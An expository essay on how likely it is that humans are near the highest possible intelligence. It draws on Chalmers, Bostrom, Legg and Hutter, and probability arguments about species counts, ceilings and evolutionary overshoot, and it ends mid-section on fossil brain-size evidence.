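# How likely it is that humans are the most intelligent species possible, and what that implies for intelligence enhancement

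## What the question asks

Humans are the most intelligent known species. The question is whether they are also close to the most intelligent species that could exist, and answers differ widely. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, an essay on the consequences of building machines more intelligent than people, finds it implausible that humans are at or near the top of the range of possible intelligence. James Miles, in *We’re as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues that evolution will never produce anything cleverer, on Earth or any other planet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage from *Superintelligence* reproduced on organism.earth, puts humans near the bottom of the range of species able to start a technological civilisation. The answer matters for intelligence enhancement, the attempt to make people cleverer by genetic, medical, surgical or educational means,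 because enhancement can achieve little if people are already close to the top.

The claim that humans are the most intelligent known species is fairly secure. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* treats humans as the most intelligent animals on Earth by most metrics, while granting that intelligence is hard to measure or even define. Bostrom's 2009 essay *Superintelligence* credits the human brain with the complex social organisation and accumulated knowledge on which civilisation depends. But all of this evidence comes from one planet, so it is weak evidence of how intelligent a species could be. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Chalmers says around a hundred billion human minds have existed so far and calls them "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds.

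### Three ceilings

The meaning of "the most intelligent possible" depends on what sets the limit. The *evolutionary ceiling* is the highest intelligence that natural selection could produce in a species. The *biological ceiling* is the highest intelligence that a brain made of neurons could have, whether evolved or designed. The *physical ceiling* is the highest intelligence that any physical system could have. *Headroom* is the gap between present human intelligence and whichever ceiling is under discussion.

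On Earth, where animals think with neurons, the evolutionary ceiling cannot be higher than the biological one, and the biological ceiling cannot be higher than the physical one. The gaps between them may be large. An engineer could rewrite a child's genes so that the brain grows larger and uses more energy than any wild animal could sustain. If that brain outperformed everything natural selection could have built, the child would be above the evolutionary ceiling but not the biological one, because the brain would still be made of neurons. A computer that outperformed every possible arrangement of neurons would be above the biological ceiling too, but physics would still limit it.

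Miles's argument concerns only the evolutionary ceiling. He argues that language and shared ideas let humans cooperate in groups far larger than kinship could hold together, and that once culture makes this possible, natural selection no longer favours cleverer brains. If he is right, human intelligence will evolve little further, but neurons might still do better in some other arrangement, so the title of his essay is broader than its argument. The Scientific American article discusses the biological ceiling, specifically whether there is a physical limit to the evolution of neuron-based intelligence in any form of life.

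Chalmers is mainly concerned with the physical ceiling. He grants that relativity and quantum mechanics, or a finite supply of energy, rule out endless growth in intelligence, but he thinks human processing is unlikely to be close to what physics allows. He is more guarded about biology, and expects an enhanced brain that keeps a biological core to run into limits of speed and perhaps of architecture. Someone could consistently agree with Miles about evolution and with Chalmers about physics while having no opinion about neurons.

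### What intelligence means here

Ordinary intelligence tests cannot measure how far humans are from the highest possible intelligence, because an IQ score only shows where a person stands within a population. Testers set the average at 100 and score everyone relative to it. Answering the question requires an absolute measure that could apply to a dog, a person or a machine.

To define intelligence, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions and looked for what they had in common. Nearly all describe an individual dealing with an environment. Most also involve success at some goal, and many stress learning, which implies that the environment holds surprises. Legg and Hutter condensed this into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The rest of this report uses "intelligence" in that sense.

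Their formal version has few parts. An agent, written π, is anything that chooses actions. An environment, written μ, answers each action with an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The total reward in any environment never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the total that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. There are infinitely many environments, so some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter weight each one by its simplicity: K(μ), its *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and every extra bit halves the weight. The agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum over all environments that a computer could in principle describe:

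Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

An agent that acts at random scores very low. So does Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight. A very simple learner scores higher than either by keeping a table of which rewards followed which actions and mostly repeating what worked. With a memory of the last two steps, it can also exploit an environment that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down". Planning ahead raises the score again. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns one-sixteenth of the reward for sliding down in the same turn, but climbing up first earns nothing. An agent that looks only one turn ahead rests, apart from occasional random climbs, while an agent that looks two turns ahead climbs.

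AIXI is at the top of the scale. It is an idealised agent that weighs every possible environment by its simplicity and the evidence so far, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so it is only a mathematical limit.

Legg and Hutter do not know where humans fall on this measure. A person would spot the pattern in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for signals from human senses, and they accept that some learning algorithms might not score much worse than a person. No one can compute Υ exactly either, because there is no general method for finding K. The definition still gives "more intelligent than" a clear meaning across very different minds.

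### Abilities that do not form one scale

A more basic worry is that intelligence may not be a single quantity that one score could measure. Maciej Henneberg, an anatomist quoted in the University of Adelaide's *Humans not smarter than animals, just different*, says that animals have different kinds of intelligence from ours, but not lower ones. In an Australian National University article, Professor Barron says that a bee can learn to navigate for kilometres around its hive, while Barron still gets lost walking home from the train. The choice of test also matters. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so an experimenter who uses only visual tests will underrate them.

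People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is a good reason to speak of one general ability in humans. The psychologist Charles Spearman named this common factor *g*. But as Chalmers observes, the same abilities need not rise and fall together in systems built differently. If one mind is better at navigation and another at language, which is more intelligent overall depends on how much weight we give each ability. There could then be many minds that no other mind beats at everything, and no single most intelligent one.

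The formula above sets the weights by program length, which is not entirely impartial because a program's length depends on the *reference machine*, the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter concede that a different reference machine can change the order in which agents rank. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents but have no full solution.

Chalmers avoids relying on a notion of intelligence by arguing about *cognitive capacities* instead. These are specific abilities on which two systems can be compared, such as programming or a particular kind of reasoning. His argument about machines requires only two of them: a capacity G such that systems with more of it can build systems with still more, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. Whether H rises with G has to be established case by case. He finds it more plausible when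 H is the ability to do science than when H is the ability to be happy.

We can also ask how far humans are from the ceiling in one capacity at a time. In memory and arithmetic, humans are clearly far below the physical limit. Legg and Hutter point out that these tasks, which people once regarded as hallmarks of human intelligence, are trivial for a machine. Capacities such as scientific reasoning need a separate argument.

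The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is meant to capture. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about. This seems a sufficient answer for enhancement, because people may choose which abilities they want more of. It is a weaker answer for comparing species, because a test written by humans may favour humans.

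### What "near the ceiling" can mean

Even if we agree on a single capacity to measure, the distance between two levels of it depends on the scale. Chalmers notes that if his own argument for an explosive growth of intelligence succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

Whether intelligence has a ceiling also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose every mind has a positive score x with no upper limit, and define a second score y = x/(1 + x). The second score ranks the minds in the same order, but it is always below 1.

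| Mind | Score x | Score y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human | 9 | 0.9 |
| A better mind | 99 | 0.99 |
| A better one still | 999 | 0.999 |

The last two columns describe the same minds on different scales. In the last column, humans score nine-tenths of the maximum and seem to have almost nothing left to gain. The middle column has no maximum, and the third mind scores 111 times as high as the human. Legg and Hutter's Υ is bounded, like the last column, because neither the weights nor the rewards can add up to more than 1. So even if we knew that humans scored 0.9 on Υ, we still wouldn't know how much room for improvement remained.

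The choice of scale affects how far above humans another mind ranks, but not whether it ranks above them. Saying that humans are "near the ceiling" therefore requires a scale based on what minds can do, such as which problems they can solve and how long they take. Chalmers asks that a measure agree reasonably well with intuitive judgements, and he reserves "superintelligence" for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If minds past some threshold could understand anything that can be understood, a property called universality, they would differ in speed and memory, so the distances between them would depend greatly on whether the scale counted those.

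Υ does not count speed of thought. The agent and the environment take turns, so thinking slowly does not lower an agent's score. Chalmers also stipulates that speed is separate from intelligence, but he still considers it important. In his reply, he imagines a being that could do in one second what took hundreds of brilliant people five years on the Manhattan Project. He ranks it at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs, even if its methods of reasoning were no better than those of humans.

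### Average people, exceptional people and societies

"Human intelligence" can refer to the average person, the most gifted person or a whole society, and the room for improvement differs for each. Chalmers sets his first threshold for machines at the average human and his second above the most intelligent human. The most intelligent person who ever lived had a brain made of neurons, so biology leaves the average person room to improve at least to that level. Claims about species usually concern averages. For example, when Miles predicts that intelligent aliens would be no cleverer than people, he means that their average IQ would be around 100.

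Societies can become more capable while individual brains stay the same. In a comment on Chalmers's essay, the economist Robin Hanson pointed to cultural development and the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade, as existing sources of growth. Chalmers replied that three points per decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might carry people past the present human range but not as far beyond it as humans are beyond mice. He does accept Hanson's observation that the intelligence of human communities has grown by something like the difference between mouse and human over the last hundred thousand years. Individual brains cannot have changed nearly that much. Psychologists make a related distinction between *fluid* intelligence, the general capacity to deal with new problems, and *crystallised* intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has acquired. Much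 of the advantage that a modern student who can do calculus has over a Stone Age ancestor comes from crystallised intelligence. The three ceilings concern what a single mind can do, so a civilisation's achievements are poor evidence of how close its members are to any of them.

### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

Nobody can inspect all possible minds, so the answer has to take the form of a probability. The *prior*, or a priori probability, is the credence a claim deserves before one takes the particular evidence at issue into account. The *posterior* is the credence it deserves afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

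P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the evidence, whether H is true or false.

Let H be the hypothesis that humans are near the biological ceiling for intelligence, and suppose its prior probability is 10%. Suppose also that researchers try a hundred ways of altering the brain and none raises intelligence. If H is true, this result is very likely, say 90%. If H is false, the probability is lower, say 30%, since the attempts may all have failed because they were clumsy. These figures are invented for the example. The probability that H is true and every attempt fails is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that H is false and every attempt fails is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, for a total of 0.36. The failures therefore raise the probability of H from 10% to 0.09/0.36, or 25%, so H is still more likely false than true.

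The ratio of 90% to 30% determines how strongly the evidence bears on H. When evidence is equally probable whether or not H is true, the ratio is 1 and the credence doesn't change. The fact that one species is more intelligent than all the others on its planet is evidence of this kind because, barring ties, every planet with life has a most intelligent species, whether that species is near a ceiling or far below it.

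### Limit points and local maxima

Chalmers states the central claim while arguing that people will build machines of human-level intelligence, that soon afterwards they will build more intelligent ones, and that these will lead to far more intelligent ones still. The second step assumes that a method which produces human-level intelligence can usually be extended a little. He says an opponent might object that humans lie at a *limit point* in the space of possible intelligences, where no system could be more intelligent, or at a *local maximum*, a design that no small change improves, though a very different design may be better. An opponent might also say that higher intelligence is possible but that humans can create nothing above their own level. Chalmers finds "not a great deal of antecedent plausibility" in these objections, meaning that he does not give any of them a high prior probability.

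The difference between limit points and local maxima is easier to see on a landscape where each location is a possible design and its height is that design's intelligence. The highest summit is the *global maximum*. A walker in fog who only steps uphill will stop at the first summit, a local maximum, however low it is. Evolution is similarly limited because it works through small changes, each of which has to be beneficial. Chalmers gives two reasons to think that machine designers would not get stuck this way. The landscape has an enormous number of dimensions, so there are very many paths, and some may stay open when others are dead ends. Designers can also notice a promising region some distance away and start there, which he calls hill-leaping. Natural selection cannot do this, so a species could be stuck at a local maximum, unable to evolve greater intelligence, while engineers still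 had plenty of room to design something more intelligent.

He says less against the limit point, only that evolution would have had to arrive at or near the maximum in the recent past, which he would find surprising. This argument from coincidence is strong against the idea that humans have reached the limits of physics, which have no evident connection with the conditions under which apes evolved. It is weaker for the biological ceiling, because selection acts on neurons directly and could in principle have pushed them close to the best they can do.

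Drew McDermott, the AI researcher who pressed Chalmers hardest on this, saw little reason to think that far-superhuman machines are possible. But he agreed that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers answered that it would be surprising even if the minimum were close to the maximum. Both expect a gap, but they disagree about its size. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument for a large one. His reason is that the space of possible computations is vast, and he would find it extremely surprising if evolution had come close to its limits.

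## The probability before any evidence: counting possible species

Chalmers thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound on intelligence. The simplest way to quantify this is to count possible species. Suppose there are N possible intelligent species, and nothing we know distinguishes ours from the others. One of them is the most intelligent, so the probability that it is ours is 1/N, or one in a million if N is a million. By the same reasoning, the probability that humans rank in the top 1% of possible species is 1%.

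The online essay *How Smart Are Humans?* gives an informal version of the argument before raising doubts about it. Humans can build computers and send things into space, and other animals can't, which suggests that the range of possible intelligence is very wide. It would then be very surprising if humans were at the top of it.

The counting version depends on three premises: there is a definite number of possible species, they can be ranked by intelligence with no ties, and ours is equally likely to hold any place in that ranking.

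### How many species are possible

N is smallest for the evolutionary ceiling and largest for the physical one, but 1/N is tiny for all three ceilings. A human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so the number of possible sequences of that length has about 1.8 billion digits. Most of those sequences would not produce a living thing, and many would produce the same species, but even a minute fraction of that number is enormous.

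The argument fails if N is infinite, because probability cannot be spread evenly over an endless list. The probabilities must add up to one, but they add up to infinity if every species gets the same positive probability, and to zero if every species gets zero. We could give some species more weight than others, as Legg and Hutter do with environments, but then the answer depends on the weights.

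Even a finite N depends on where we draw the lines between species. If the only possible intelligent species were humans and a kind of large-brained bird, humans would have a 1/2 chance of being the more intelligent. If we then divided the birds into ten species that differed only in plumage, N would rise to 11 and the chance for humans would fall to 1/11, although no one's intelligence had changed. Terrence Fine makes a general version of this objection, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. Someone who knows nothing about a set of alternatives also knows nothing about their subdivisions, yet dividing probability equally among the alternatives gives different answers from dividing it equally among the subdivisions.

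### Equal chances for every rank

The premise of equal chances applies the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named and criticized. According to the principle, if we know of no reason to favour one alternative over another, they are equally probable relative to what we know. This works well when a prize is behind one of three doors. Here the alternatives are ranks, from the least intelligent possible species to the most intelligent, so we can call the premise *rank indifference*.

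People often defend a premise like this with the *mediocrity principle*. *Superhabitable Worlds* (2014) discusses a version in which an item drawn at random from several categories is more likely to come from the most numerous one. Nearly all possible species are not the most intelligent, so ours probably isn't either. The computer scientist Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives a historical version: Copernicus taught us that the universe does not revolve around the Earth, and Darwin taught us that we differ little from apes, so we should not expect human intelligence to be special either.

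*Superhabitable Worlds* objects to using the principle to infer that most inhabited planets resemble Earth, because nobody drew Earth at random. Humans weren't drawn at random from a list of possible species either, so I think the objection succeeds against anyone who treats 1/N as a physical chance, like the chance of drawing a particular ball from an urn.

 It has less force against 1/N as a degree of belief, which needs only that our knowledge treats the candidates alike.

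We know that our species is clever enough to ask whether it is the most intelligent possible. The list should therefore contain only species that could ask this question, which makes N smaller but still very large.

The mediocrity principle also goes wrong when people use it to choose between theories. *Are We Typical?* (2007) imagines two theories, one saying that intelligent beings probably live in Jupiter's atmosphere and the other saying that none live there. Jupiter is much larger than the Earth, so if the first theory isוב right, Jovians probably far outnumber humans, and humans are not typical of the solar system's intelligent beings. It would be absurd to conclude from this, without looking at Jupiter, that there are no Jovians. For the same reason, we cannot dismiss a theory of brains just because it puts humans in an unusual position.

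### The best of a sample

Humans are the most intelligent species we have seen, so they are more likely to be the most intelligent possible than a species picked at random. Suppose the species we have seen are n draws from the N possible ones, and that the draws are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have come is equally probable. The most intelligent species in the sample is the most intelligent possible exactly when the sample contains the top species. Each of the N species has the same chance of being in the sample, so the probability that humans are the most intelligent species possible is n/N.

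*Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver 2007) puts the number of species that have ever lived on Earth at about 100 million. If these were a random sample of a trillion possible species, the probability that they would include the most intelligent one would be one in ten thousand.

A similar argument gives the chance that the next species drawn will beat the best so far. The best of n + 1 species is equally likely to appear at any point in the order, so it is the last one drawn with probability 1/(n + 1). For example, the second draw beats the first with probability 1/2, and the third beats both earlier draws with probability 1/3. *Extremes and Records* (2019) derives this result for independent draws from any continuous distribution. This is useful because nobody knows how intelligence is distributed among possible species.

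The two results agree. For independent draws, whether one draw sets a record is independent of whether earlier draws did, so the probabilities of failing to set a record multiply. The probability that the best of n species survives m further draws is

n/(n + 1) × (n + 1)/(n + 2) × … × (n + m − 1)/(n + m) = n/(n + m)

If the further draws use up the whole list, n + m is N and the answer is n/N again.

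We know of only one species that has built advanced technology, so for technological species n is 1. If astronomers discovered another, the probability that it was more intelligent than us would be 50%. If they discovered nine others, the probability that at least one was more intelligent would be 90%. These figures assume that the discovered species are a fair sample, but the species we are most likely to detect may be unusually good at building transmitters.

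### Why Earth's species are not independent draws

The figure of one in ten thousand comes from counting 100 million species as 100 million separate attempts at intelligence, which is too many because Earth's species are related and so resemble each other. The problem is the same as with the birds that differ only in plumage, but milder.

Statisticians who compare species measure how much this matters with the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information as the related ones. Bartoszek (2015) gives it in *Phylogenetic effective sample size* as 1 + p(n − 1), where n is the number of species and p ranges from 0, when the whole group counts as one observation, to 1, when every species counts in full.

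*Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation* (Ané, 2008) models a trait that changes at random along each branch of a family tree, so that two species share all the changes that happened before their lineages split. The effective sample size for estimating the ancestor's trait was only 6.11 on a tree of 49 mammal species and 5.54 on a tree of 25 plant species. Adding more species helps little, because the effective size cannot exceed kT/t, where k is the number of branches that leave the root, t is the length of the shortest of them, and T is the distance from the root to the present. If two branches leave the root and each runs for a third of that distance before dividing, the limit is 2 × 3 = 6, even for a tree with a million species.

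Ané's numbers apply to estimating an average. The effective sample size for finding a maximum would be different, but the correction goes in the same direction. If a sample contains two nearly identical sister species and one distant relative, the distant relative has about a 1/2 chance of being the most intelligent, compared with 1/3 if the three were exchangeable draws. This is because the two sisters count as almost one draw.

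Lineweaver makes the biological case for a small n. Animals whose eyes are cited as having evolved independently share the genes and light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestors had already evolved. These animals have been separate for only about 500 million of the 4,000 million years of their history. Dolphins and humans both have large brains for their size, but their common ancestor of about 85 million years ago already had a head, a small brain and a long-established set of genes for modifying it. All animals with heads descend from one species that lived some 600 or 700 million years ago. Life on another planet would probably share none of this history. Earth's species are therefore closer to one draw than to 100 million draws from what evolution can produce anywhere.

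It is also uncertain which species to count as intelligent. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) casts doubt on whether human intelligence is as singular as people have assumed, because crows use tools, while wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes follow another's gaze. Even a second species with human-like intelligence would add little to n if it was closely related to us, as the Neanderthals were.

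### What one planet's record can show

Some species has to come first on every planet with life, and two further facts make the human lead on Earth even less impressive.

We chose intelligence as the trait to compare species by. Lineweaver points out that elephants have longer noses for their size than any of their living relatives, and that noses get shorter as we trace the elephant's ancestors back in time. A graph of nose length that ended with elephants would make evolution seem to tend towards long noses. Graphs of brain size that end with humans have the same fault, because their makers picked a trait in which humans are extreme. Lineweaver is arguing against the idea that evolution tends towards intelligence in general, but his argument also applies to rankings, because almost any species comes first at something.

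A species has to be intelligent to ask which species is the most intelligent, so almost any species that asks will find that it is the most intelligent on its own planet. If this were certain for a species near the biological ceiling on intelligence and 98% likely for one far below it, then finding that we are the most intelligent species on Earth would raise a 5% credence that we are near the ceiling to only 5.1%.

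Carl Shulman and Bostrom examined this kind of bias, an *observation selection effect*, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), which asked a related question: whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that intelligence is easy to evolve. They compared a scenario in which most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one in which only one such planet in 10^1000 does. In either scenario, every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, so we may not be able to tell which scenario is true just from the fact that we evolved. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) similarly argues that our being the only such species on Earth fits a 0.01 probability of such a species evolving about as well as a probability of 10^−100.

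The extent of the bias depends on which rule we use to reason from our own existence, and these rules are disputed. Our existence strongly supports the easy scenario under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, we have to look for evidence that observers were not certain to find.

Traits that evolved outside our own ancestry provide some evidence of how easily such traits evolve. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours. Finding it on Earth then makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, because observers could have evolved without it. The same reasoning applies to animal intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was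 a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lineages split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also became clever independently. So it was probably not extraordinarily hard for evolution to get from the first nervous systems to a brain like a crow's.

Shulman and Bostrom caution that the brain of an octopus or a crow may work in a way that evolution cannot extend to human-level intelligence, much as a chess program cannot become a general thinker. They add that the common ancestor these animals share with humans may have had an obscure, extremely improbable feature that all its clever descendants needed. And because no other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, evolving from a crow's level to a human's could still be hard.

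The timing of evolution bears on that last stretch. Suppose many people each have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. They will have spent about the same fraction of the hour on a lock that normally takes ten hours as on one that normally takes a million years, and they will have about that much time left at the end. If intelligence required steps that were hard in the same sense, a large amount of time left suggests that there were few of them. Suppose Earth has 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. The same model implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

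All of this evidence is about levels of intelligence up to our own, so it does not show whether higher levels are possible. Earth has no cleverer species, but we would expect that even if cleverer species could easily evolve. If one had appeared before us, its members would probably be asking this question instead of us. One is unlikely to appear now because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, humans have caused mass extinctions and are firmly established as the dominant tool-user.

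### The answer depends on the scale

Perhaps we can avoid counting species by assigning probabilities to levels of intelligence instead. Let x be human ability as a fraction of the maximum possible. If we know nothing about x, it seems natural to treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally probable. The probability that humans are in the top 1% of the scale, with x above 0.99, is then 1%.

But someone else could apply the same rule to a different measure of the same ability. Let x be the chance of getting one step of a problem right. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting a ten-step problem right is x^10. A person who treats every value of x^10 as equally probable will say that x is above 0.99 with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Using a different number of steps gives a different probability.

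| Quantity treated as uniform | Probability that x is above 0.99 |
| --- | --- |
| x^(1/10) | 0.1% |
| x | 1% |
| x^10 | 9.6% |
| x^100 | 63.4% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same paradox with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every side length is equally probable, half of the cubes have sides shorter than six inches. If every face area is equally probable, a quarter do, and if every volume is equally probable, an eighth do. The physicist Edwin Jaynes's remedy was to give equivalent statements of a problem the same probabilities, which sometimes leaves only one possible assignment. It is hard to see what would single one out for intelligence, because single steps and ten-step problems are both reasonable things to measure. Critics of indifference conclude that someone who is ignorant should hold a range of probabilities, or none. In the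 intelligence example, the range would run from well under 1% to more than 60%.

Ranks avoid the difficulty, because stretching a scale never changes the order of the species on it. The results n/N and 1/(n + 1) therefore hold on every scale. But they don't show whether a new species that beats the old record would do so by a little or a lot, which matters for enhancement. *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that the distance between humans and other animals may be smaller than it looks. Humans might be only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates and owe the rest of their lead to language, which lets them build up knowledge over generations. A gain from acquiring language might not be repeatable, so the human lead over apes would be poor evidence that another species could be equally far above us.

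### A ceiling that many species reach

The weakest premise of the counting argument is that no species tie. Suppose intelligence has a ceiling not far above the level needed for civilisation, and many lineages reach it. Many species would then tie at the highest level, each as intelligent as a species can be, so N would no longer matter.

Miles's claim that intelligent aliens would be no cleverer than people is a hypothesis of this kind. He also proposes a lower ceiling for animals without language, set by the need for stable groups. If he is right, humans are both at the evolutionary ceiling and ordinary, so the mediocrity principle gives no reason to doubt his hypothesis.

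*An introduction to a general records theory* (2019) proves that, for independent draws from one distribution, new records eventually stop if and only if the distribution has a finite highest value and a draw has a positive probability of hitting it exactly. Otherwise new records continue forever. But even then, every technological species could be near the ceiling, for example if they all scored between 0.98 and 1 on some meaningful scale with a maximum of 1.

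We therefore have to average over the hypotheses. Let c be our credence that there is a low ceiling and that humans have reached its neighbourhood, and let q be the probability that humans are near the top if there is no such ceiling. The total probability that humans are near the top is

c + (1 − c) × q

With c at 5% and q at 1%, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%. The ceiling hypothesis contributes five of those six percentage points. Lengthening the list of possible species hardly changes the total, as the last column shows.

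| Credence in a low ceiling (c) | Total if q is 1% | Total if q is one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 6% | 5% |
| 20% | 21% | 20% |

Anyone whose final answer is one in a million must therefore be almost certain that there is no low ceiling on intelligence. Counting species cannot justify that certainty, because the count assumes that possible species do not cluster at such a ceiling.

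The average also changes what we should expect from a second technological species. If species at a low ceiling tie exactly, the probability that the second species is more intelligent than us falls from 50% to 47.5%, because we now give a tie 5% credence. We would learn much more about the ceiling from discovering such a species than from anything on Earth. Suppose its abilities closely matched ours, and such a match has a probability of 90% if there is a low ceiling and 5% if there is not. Our credence in a low ceiling would then rise from 5% to about 49%. If the species were far more intelligent than us, we would know that evolution has no ceiling at our level.

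We have to choose c from what we know about brains, evolution and physics. Walsh, who was arguing against runaway growth in machine intelligence, thinks general considerations don't settle the matter. He argues that intelligence may have a limit, since complex systems often have limits that nobody would have predicted from their parts. His example is Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships per person, inferred from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that humans are at or close to a limit on intelligence, but "equally, there's little reason why any such limits are necessarily far beyond" human intelligence.

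It would be a mistake to turn that into a 50% chance of each, because we have no more reason to give "near" and "far" equal probabilities than to do so for the two halves of the cube factory's range. Walsh's remark does count against setting c at zero. It applies less to some ceilings than to others, because he expects the physical limits on an electronic or quantum machine to be much higher than the biological and chemical limits on a brain. Someone who agrees with him could reasonably consider a low evolutionary or biological ceiling several times as likely as a low physical one. The probability that humans are near the top would then differ between the ceilings by about the same factor.

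## Whether the first species to build a civilisation is barely clever enough

Bostrom's argument starts from how humans became as intelligent as they are, which counting possible species doesn't take into account. In *Superintelligence*, he says we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled this niche because we got there first, not because we are especially well suited to it. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* repeats a similar saying, that humans are "as stupid as they can be" for a species that took over the world, since any less intelligent ancestor able to do it would have done it first.

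The argument assumes that starting a civilisation takes some minimum intelligence, that our ancestors' intelligence rose in small steps, that civilisation began soon after they passed the minimum, and that evolution has added little intelligence since. If all four assumptions are true, humans today are only slightly above the minimum. If a less intelligent ancestor could have built cities, it would have done so, and civilisation would have started earlier, at a lower level of intelligence.

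According to Technically Exists' blog essay *How intelligent are we?*, rat-like animals took about 50 million years to evolve brains like a chimpanzee's, which involved major changes in structure. Evolving from there to a human brain took only about 5 million years and minor changes. The essay infers that this last stretch was gradual and unlikely to have finished exactly when civilisation began. Farming is about 12,000 years old, or roughly 480 generations, which leaves little time for further evolution.

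A civilisation needs more than intelligence. Bostrom also lists upright posture and opposable thumbs. A species with a good enough brain but no hands might keep getting cleverer for millions of years before it evolved them, and by then it would be far above the minimum intelligence a civilisation requires. So humans are barely above that minimum only if intelligence was the last, or nearly the last, requirement our ancestors met. They had hands and upright posture long before large brains, so neither of those came last. But a stable climate, a store of knowledge, a large population or language might have come last, and each of the main objections to Bostrom proposes one of these.

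### How far past the floor

Suppose first that intelligence did come last. The step that carries a species past the floor will usually carry it a little beyond, and this excess is the *overshoot*. Renewal theory, the branch of probability that deals with running totals of random amounts, gives its average size. If X is the size of a step and the floor is many steps above the starting point, the expected overshoot is

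E[X²] / (2E[X])

where E[X] is the average step and E[X²] is the average of the squared steps.

To see why, suppose the steps lie end to end along a line, and the floor is a point far along it. The chance that the floor falls within a particular step is proportional to that step's length, so the step containing it has an average length of E[X²]/E[X]. The floor is equally likely to be anywhere within that step, so on average half of the step lies beyond it.

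If step sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 2 units, E[X] is 1 and E[X²] is 4/3, so the expected overshoot is two-thirds of a unit. If instead 99 steps in 100 are 1 unit and the other is 100 units, E[X] is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99 and E[X²] is 0.99 + 100 = 100.99. The expected overshoot is then 100.99/3.98, or about 25 units, which is 38 times as large as in the first case even though the average step has only doubled.

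| Steps | Average step | Expected overshoot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of size 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 100 of size 100, the rest 1 | 1.99 | 25.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 of size 1,000, the rest 1 | 2.00 | 250.4 |

In the third row, the rare large steps cover about half of the line, so about half the time one of them crosses the floor, overshooting it by 50 units on average. Otherwise the overshoot is about half a unit. A small average step is therefore not enough, and the second premise has to rule out rare large steps. If intelligence can also fall, the formula still works as long as X is the rise from one record level to the next.

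If something other than intelligence came last, we have to add the growth that took place while the species waited. With growth at a rate r for a time T, the expected distance above the floor is

E[X²] / (2E[X]) + rT

Anyone who objects to Bostrom therefore has to show that some step was very large, or that the wait was long enough for evolution to add a lot of intelligence.

### Whether the steps were small

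Fossils preserve the size of the brain but not its abilities, so they test the second premise only indirectly. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 skulls of humans and their extinct relatives, using 1,000 possible family trees. It found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the more recent ones. This contradicts the view that brain size stayed constant for long periods and then rose in short bursts.

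Other researchers see more stopping and starting in the growth of the brain. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes a rise in brain size from about 350 ml in the earliest members of our lineage to an average of 1,499 ml late in the Old Stone Age, with frequent periods of no growth. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, identifies two periods of growth, one from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and another from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, each following a long standstill.

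This dispute hardly affects the overshoot, which depends on the size of the steps, not the time between them. Gingerich estimates that brain size typically changes by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next. Most of these changes cancel out, leaving a long-run rise of only about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. A lineage whose brain size rose this way would probably overshoot any given size by only a fraction of a standard deviation.

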